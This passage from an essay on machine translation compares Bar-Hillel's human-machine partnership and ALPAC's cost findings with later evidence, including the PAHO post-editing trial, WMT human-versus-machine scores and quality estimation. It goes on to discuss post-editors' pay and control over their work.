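The answers to a questionnaire were less favorable to Bar-Hillel's original plan, in which the post-editor need not know the source language. Only one of the 23 seldom had to look at the Russian. Eight said they almost had to translate it to edit properly, and the other fourteen were in between. The committee concluded that an editor still needed the original at hand. Several people also complained that the machine offered too many alternative words, which is a drawback of the rough but reliable output that Bar-Hillel preferred.

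Eleven of the translators were still willing to post-edit regularly for less than their usual rate per word, and six of them would have accepted half or less. At the speeds they recorded, ten of the eleven would have earned less per hour. An agency could therefore have cut its costs by paying editors less, even if the machine saved no labour.

### The Air Force's costs

The US Air Force was already using a human-machine partnership on a large scale. From February 1964, its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio put about 100,000 Russian words a day through a computer and had people edit the output. The consultants Arthur D. Little studied the costs for the Air Force, and ALPAC used their figures. The table gives dollars per thousand Russian words. Some figures in the machine row are calculated from the shares of the total that the consultants reported.

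| | Translating | Layout and figures | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | 22.97 | 14.15 | 2.97 | 40 |
| Machine and post-editors | about 19 | about 14 | about 3 | 36 |
| Outside contractors | 24.57 | 5.40 | 2.97 | 33 |

In the machine row, the $19 consists of about $8 for typing and computing and $11 for post-editing. Editing therefore cost about half as much as staff translation, at $23, and half was the limit Bar-Hillel had forecast. The partnership was cheaper than either alternative for the translating alone, but its total cost was higher than the contractors' because they charged much less for inserting the figures and equations.

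These figures understate the cost of machine translation because they leave out overheads and equipment. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau, was a much cheaper competitor. It paid specialists to translate at home in their spare time and charged $16 per thousand English words, which is $21.60 per thousand Russian words because the English translation has more words than the original. It promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force's machine system. The delays came from post-editing, production and queues at the many stages.

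The quality comparison is less clear. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked five translations from the bureau and five from the Air Force, and generally preferred the bureau's. But one of the Air Force's five was an unedited human draft, which six of the seven judges ranked last. Even with that draft included, the difference was not statistically significant.

ALPAC also compared staffing options for an imaginary agency that needed 11 million words of Russian translated a year. The agency could employ 25 translators, or 22 people to run the machine system, 14 of whom would be post-editors who knew Russian. The committee thought the agency might as well hire a few more translators. Yet the machine system would have cut the number of Russian speakers from 25 to 14, or by more than 40 percent, the kind of reduction in bilingual staff that Bar-Hillel had promised. This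 reduction had little value because the committee found no shortage of translators. The bureau alone had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

### Giving the translator a better dictionary

ALPAC was more impressed by two European offices where people did the translating and the computer only helped with vocabulary. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the English terms they wanted help with. An operator typed these in, and the computer printed a glossary of their German equivalents in the order the terms occurred.

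The agency tested the idea by giving two translators the same technical text. One had ordinary dictionaries, reference works and access to experts, while the other had only the glossary. They swapped methods for a second text, and another pair repeated the procedure with two more texts. The translators took 50 to 86 percent longer without the glossary, 66 percent on average, and made a third fewer errors with it. The test was better designed than ALPAC's own trial because each translator tried both methods, though it involved only four people.

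The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg used a computer to print terms in context. Operators typed in the whole sentence containing a difficult term, and the computer printed the stored sentences that shared the most words with it, along with their translations. Each query added to the store, so the system became more useful the more it was used. The head of the office estimated that translators spent at least a quarter of their time on terminology, and up to three quarters when a document was difficult.

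Based on these two offices, the National Academy of Sciences report estimates that such aids save about half of a translator's time, which would reduce the cost of translating 11 million words to about $310,000. Post-edited machine translation would cost about $400,000 and ordinary staff translation $440,000. But if work takes 66 percent longer without a glossary, the glossary saves only 40 percent of the time, and the total is closer to $340,000, not counting the glossary system itself. That is still less than post-editing, but only slightly less than the $350,000 for outside contractors and well above the $240,000 for specialists working from home.

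These aids were partnerships too, but they divided the work differently from the kind that had interested Bar-Hillel most. He had doubted that a commercial service would soon find a use for an automatic dictionary alone, but he was thinking of the Harvard program, which looked up every word and left an editor to make sense of the result. The Mannheim translators read the text first and asked only about the words they didn't know. One person in ALPAC's trial suggested much the same approach, in which the translator would be given a vocabulary list and left to translate.

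### What ALPAC recommended

ALPAC found that nobody had achieved useful unedited machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody would soon do so. It recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by its use for translation. It also recommended work on improving translation, including ways to speed up human translators, tests of quality, and comparisons of the speed and cost of different machine aids.

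Much of this matches what Bar-Hillel had already said. He too had wanted to separate basic linguistics from practical translation, and in 1962 he had called for a "judicious and modest use of mechanical aids". The committee also left open his 1960 question of how best to divide the work. It asked whether special glossaries, dictionary look-up or a rough machine translation would help the translator most, and thought that such aids needed good engineering.

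Bar-Hillel and ALPAC disagreed about whether there was a shortage of people who could translate science. Bar-Hillel's case had started from this shortage, but Dostert had doubted it in 1952, and evidence now supported his doubts. Also in 1952, Bar-Hillel had asked whether it would be cheaper to train more bilinguals. ALPAC concluded that it sometimes would be, at least for scientists who read a lot of Russian, since studies suggested that they could learn to read it in their own field in 200 hours or less.

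Harry Josselson, a linguist who led the translation research at Wayne State University, did not think costs should settle the matter yet. In *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*, Josselson (1971) called any cost estimate for practical MT highly conjectural, because prices fall only after a system is in use. He agreed with Bar-Hillel about the partnership, which he called a "symbiosis between man and machine", and wanted it to cover every stage of the work. His objection is reasonable for a young technology, but it could be used to excuse any expensive project, and by then the Air Force had been running its system for years.

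### "High quality" for whom?

In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), Bar-Hillel wrote that the ideal of matching a good human translator by machine had "led to a dead end". He named three substitutes to investigate: human translation with machine aids, machine translation with human help, and unaided machine translation of low quality. These were his old alternatives, with the partnership split in two according to whether the human or the machine did most of the translating. He wrote that research was roughly back where it had started 19 years earlier, but without the utopian hopes.

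Bar-Hillel's reasons had broadened since his "box in the pen" example. To understand a text fully, a translator has to consider who wrote it, for whom, when, and what the writer expected readers to know already. Linguists had no adequate theory of this, and he did not know how much a translation would suffer if these considerations were left out. He suggested finding out by asking human translators to ignore them deliberately, then showing the results to different users.

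He also conceded that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense", since a translation that satisfies one user may not satisfy another, or even the same user in a different situation. Poor output might become acceptable if, for example, the user could ask the computer questions about it. He therefore argued that every program should be tested on its users immediately. The user was "the first and final judge" and would have to decide how much quality to trade for speed.

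Since 1951, Bar-Hillel had offered a choice between giving up full automation and giving up quality. That choice changes if quality depends on the user, because the same unedited page can be good enough for one reader and useless to another. But users who cannot read the original can judge only whether a translation is quick and readable enough, not whether it is accurate.

Bar-Hillel's paper appeared as an appendix to a study for the US Air Force that reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Lehmann and Stachowitz drew on conferences at the University of Texas and contributions from about twenty consultants. They recommended further support for the research because "quality translations can be achieved in the near future". They argued that computers and programming were no longer serious obstacles and that the remaining problem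 was language.

Lehmann and Stachowitz regarded computer-assisted translation as a second choice, proposed out of "desperation". Their example was a scheme by the computational linguist Martin Kay that is very close to Bar-Hillel's plan of 1952. Several people who knew only the source language and several who knew only the target language helped the machine, and passed the hardest problems to one bilingual person. Lehmann and Stachowitz said the scheme's staff would make it cost more than machine translation alone, but gave no figures.

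Their best evidence was that scientists at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, always chose an overnight machine translation when they could have had a human one within two weeks. This supports Bar-Hillel's new view of quality as well as the case for automation, since these readers had decided that rough output was good enough for them.

The two sides were therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. The study also held that standards must depend on the user and the purpose. By that definition, "quality translations" could fall well short of the average qualified translator's work, which was Bar-Hillel's standard for quality in 1960. Lehmann and Stachowitz said a machine would need a comprehensive dictionary and grammar to match the most accurate human translation. They acknowledged that existing dictionaries were inadequate and that the necessary linguistic techniques did not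 yet exist for any appreciable part of any language.

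## Translators and machines since 1980: how his predictions fared

Bar-Hillel wanted the human to work before the machine started or after it finished, because of how people ran computers in the 1950s. Screens and keyboards removed that constraint. In 1980 Martin Kay, whose earlier scheme had resembled Bar-Hillel's 1952 plan, proposed a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor with a few extra functions for translation. The translator would stay in charge while machines took over "gradually, almost imperceptibly", starting with clerical tasks. Kay expected the program to flag uncertain translations and learn from corrections. The translator could also fix a mistake before it led to others.

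Interaction did not always save time. In the 1970s, Brigham Young University built a system that consulted a person while it translated. Alan Melby, who worked on it, found that a 250-word document needed about 30 minutes of interaction, roughly as long as a translator took to write a first draft. That is about eight words a minute, close to the average speed in ALPAC's trial. In 1993 Kenneth Church and Eduard Hovy suggested that the translator should type while the machine offered to complete the word or phrase. A bad suggestion would do little harm because the translator could type over it. Later systems revise their suggestions as the translator works and learn from the translator's corrections. For example, if a system gives an Arabic verb a masculine ending when the subject is a woman, correcting it also improves the system's later suggestions.

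### Post-editing at a health agency

The Pan American Health Organization in Washington stayed closer to Bar-Hillel's original plan. It had built its own systems for translating between Spanish and English, and in October 1987 it began a trial to decide how far to rely on them. Vasconcellos, who managed the trial, describes it in *Long-term Data for an MT Policy* (1989). The organisation hired two translators to post-edit, one into each language, and sent the overflow to contractors. Over eight and a half months, the systems translated 382 of the 530 jobs, about 1.27 million words. The other jobs had complicated layouts or no text that the computer could read.

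The post-editor working into English averaged 2,546 words a day, including periods with no work, compared with the United Nations standard of 2,000 for ordinary translation. The post-editor reached 7,000 on busy days, and experienced contractors managed 4,000 to 6,000. The trial did not time the same people translating unaided, so any estimate of the time saved depends on whether the UN standard was close to their normal speed.

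The organisation also asked its staff whether each translation was good enough, without telling them how it had been produced. They were satisfied with 85 percent of the machine translations and 78 percent of the human ones, but they returned only 32 forms for human translations, too few to show a real difference. One complaint about a human translation read, "Machine translation is not good enough. I practically had to rewrite it."

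Bar-Hillel predicted in 1960 that a human-machine partnership could compete on cost within three to five years. The trial suggests that he was right about the partnership but roughly twenty years too early. The post-editors were professional translators who knew both languages, so the gain came from making bilinguals faster rather than replacing them with people who knew only one language.

### Where machines now match translators

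The best regular comparison of machines with professional translators comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. For most languages, annotators mark the errors in each translation and score it out of 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report results for 15 language pairs that included a human translation. The human was in the top group for only six of them. Some of the scores were:

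| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Humans also came first in translating from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two systems from English to Korean. The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain the pattern. The best machine beat the human in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with little training data, but lost in Japanese. In Maasai, neither the human nor any machine reached 10 points.

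By these scores, machines have reached Bar-Hillel's 1960 standard, the work of an average qualified translator, for several language pairs. However, Kocmi and colleagues point out that the human versions, though produced by professionals, were not revised as thoroughly as a sworn or published translation. The ratings are also uneven. A single annotator scored all the Czech to German translations, and a researcher who rechecked some of the Serbian results found that annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors.

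The results also depend on the test texts. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that in the WMT campaigns that use the most detailed error marking, human translations came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024. The organisers then deliberately chose harder texts. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes an older WMT test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 set as much harder.

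*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the human scores for the 2026 set and finds that translators who worked from scratch came first overall. Human translations were available for only six of the sixteen language pairs studied. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues had also entered their own translations, which they made by using software to choose among the translations of seven models. On the same passages, these scored about as well as translation from scratch for software text, and about as well as post-edited translation for news.

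Speech was harder for the machines, which worked from automatic transcripts of videos, while annotators judged the translations against the videos. The machine-made set scored 14 points below translation from scratch, although much of the gap came from choosing the output of weaker models. The six strongest systems scored roughly 76 to 80 on spoken material, compared with 83 for human translators on a different selection. The machine-made set was also weaker on social media posts, which came with screenshots.

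### What editing adds

In 2022 Gabriele Sarti and colleagues had eighteen professional translators work from English into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing the output of one of two machine translation systems. Editing was consistently faster, but the time saved varied widely with the system and the language. The translators in ALPAC's study had saved no time on average with the machines of the 1960s.

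The 2026 WMT scores allow a rough comparison of quality. If every passage counts equally, translation from scratch ranks first and post-editing eighth, behind six unedited systems. But the translators who post-edited seem to have had harder passages. Kanojia and colleagues compared each kind of human work with their machine-made set, using only the passages that both had translated. Translation from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than the machine-made set and post-editing 5.8 points higher, so the two methods look about equally good.

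The six strongest unedited systems beat the same machine-made set by an average of 5.9 points across all sixteen language pairs. The margin ranged from 2.7 to 9.5 points in the six pairs that had human translations. The comparison is only indirect, but it gives little sign that editing improves on the best raw output. Bar-Hillel had assumed that the quality would come from the editor.

A machine can also do the editing. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) reports that language models can match human post-editors when given simple instructions, although seeing the whole document did not consistently help them. For some texts, the human share of the work can now reach zero, which Bar-Hillel doubted would ever happen.

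Automatic scores are a poor way to decide which translations are best. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked post-edited translations at or near the top in every language pair, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations from scratch. The judge may give higher scores to polished text, or lower scores to translations that depart from the structure of the original. The human scores support the second explanation, since people ranked translations from scratch first.

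### Errors that read well

If Bar-Hillel was right that post-editors miss plausible mistranslations, edited text should contain few small errors but a fair number of serious ones. The 2026 scores fit this pattern. Annotators marked 0.81 errors per passage in post-edited translations and 1.22 in translations from scratch. But the post-edited translations had slightly more major errors, 0.36 per passage against 0.30. Major errors made up 44 percent of all errors in the post-edited translations and 25 percent in those from scratch.

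This evidence is weak because the two kinds of translation covered different passages, and the figures do not separate errors the editor missed from errors the editor introduced. The annotators also miss errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people often disagreed about which errors to mark, and so did language models. Still, the figures suggest that any extra risk from smooth output is modest when the editor is a professional.

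That editor usually needs to know the source language to catch errors such as wrong names. "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited" reads well even if the original was about Vicente Siso. Kim and colleagues put wrong names and six other kinds of error into the human translations that automatic metrics use as a standard of comparison. A reliable metric should give a machine translation a lower score when the human translation contains a wrong name. The most reliable metric they tested gave it a higher score 23 percent of the time, and an older one that compares strings of characters did so 98 percent of the time.

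People did much better. Native speakers who saw the original with the correct and altered versions preferred the correct one in 99.8 percent of cases, averaged over all seven kinds of error, and called the rest ties. Their task was easier than editing because they could compare the altered version with a correct one. A post-editor who knows only the target language has nothing to compare the translation with, and would have no reason to doubt the sentence about Picasso. A second translation program could supply a comparison, but it might make the same mistake.

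### Choosing what a person should check

Quality estimation is meant to save editors time by showing them which sentences to check. The software compares a translation with the original, without needing a human translation for reference, and scores it or marks the doubtful parts. A translation service can then publish the sentences that score well and send the rest to a person. Bar-Hillel proposed a similar separation in 1960, but he wanted smooth output only where it was reliable, whereas quality estimation lets the machine produce smooth output everywhere and flags the doubtful parts afterwards.

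One scheme in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) of the European Association for Machine Translation uses a jury of several language models to check whether a translation is free of major errors and can be published without editing. In tests on nine language pairs and three subject areas, the jury nearly always did at least as well as its best member. The researchers conclude that companies could fully automate this decision.

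Kanojia and colleagues used other software of this type to choose the best of many candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Most were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. A language-identification program removed these errors, and any editor who knew the target language would have spotted them at once.

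Subtler errors are harder to fix. When the team tested three quality-estimation programs on pairs of translations that people had scored, the programs matched the human preference only 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of the programs flagged 6.77 errors per paragraph, while human annotators marked 0.72. An editor who checked every flag would spend most of the time on passages that annotators had found acceptable. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025) also reports that systems still had trouble catching errors without raising many false alarms.

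*QE4PE* (2025) tested whether highlighting doubtful words helped professional post-editors. The highlights made those working from English into Italian significantly faster but had little effect on those working into Dutch. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators given highlights were slower with them, some taking up to twice as long. Better software may improve these results, but highlights save time only if they are usually right.

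Some institutions divide the work between translators and machines according to how the text will be used. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that requires health care providers receiving federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text affects a patient's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. The rule defines a qualified translator as someone proficient in both languages, so Bar-Hillel's one-language post-editor would not qualify.

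The case for unedited output is strongest where a person would be too slow or unavailable, as Bar-Hillel said of military operations. The same conference proceedings include work on translation in 14 languages for asylum reception centres, and on a small model that turns emergency information into simple English. These readers cannot wait for an editor, but a mistake could harm them.

### Pay, monotony and control

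Translators have objected to post-editing partly because it pays less per word. The Pan American Health Organization paid its contractors $36 per thousand words for editing and $72 for translating, so an editor had to work twice as fast to earn the same. Experienced contractors edited fast enough to earn at least as much as they would have by translating at the UN standard. In ALPAC's trial, by contrast, nearly all the translators who had offered to edit at a discount would have earned less per hour by doing so.

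A lower rate is therefore fair to the translator only if editing saves enough time to make up for it, and the time saved varies with the language and the text. A fixed discount makes the translator bear the risk that editing will take longer than expected. Hourly pay would leave that risk with the client, who chose to use machine translation.

The complaint about monotony is also old. In 1993 Church and Hovy, drawing on user studies since 1966, called post-editing an "extremely boring, tedious and unrewarding chore". One remedy was phrase completion, which they proposed. The Pan American Health Organization gave its post-editors other work as well, and the one working into English made about 3,400 changes to the machine's dictionaries between jobs. Much of the early drudgery came from repeatedly correcting the same crude errors. Current systems make fewer of these, but searching fluent text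 for a rare mistake may be just as tedious.

Loss of control matters most when the translator remains responsible for the result. *CHORUS* (2026) describes a system that gives professional translators AI assistants for different parts of the job but leaves the translators in charge of quality. This is close to what Kay proposed in 1980, with far more capable machines. It solves the problem of control only if clients also pay for enough time to check the assistants' work, since translators who have to approve a text without reading the original carefully have little control over it.
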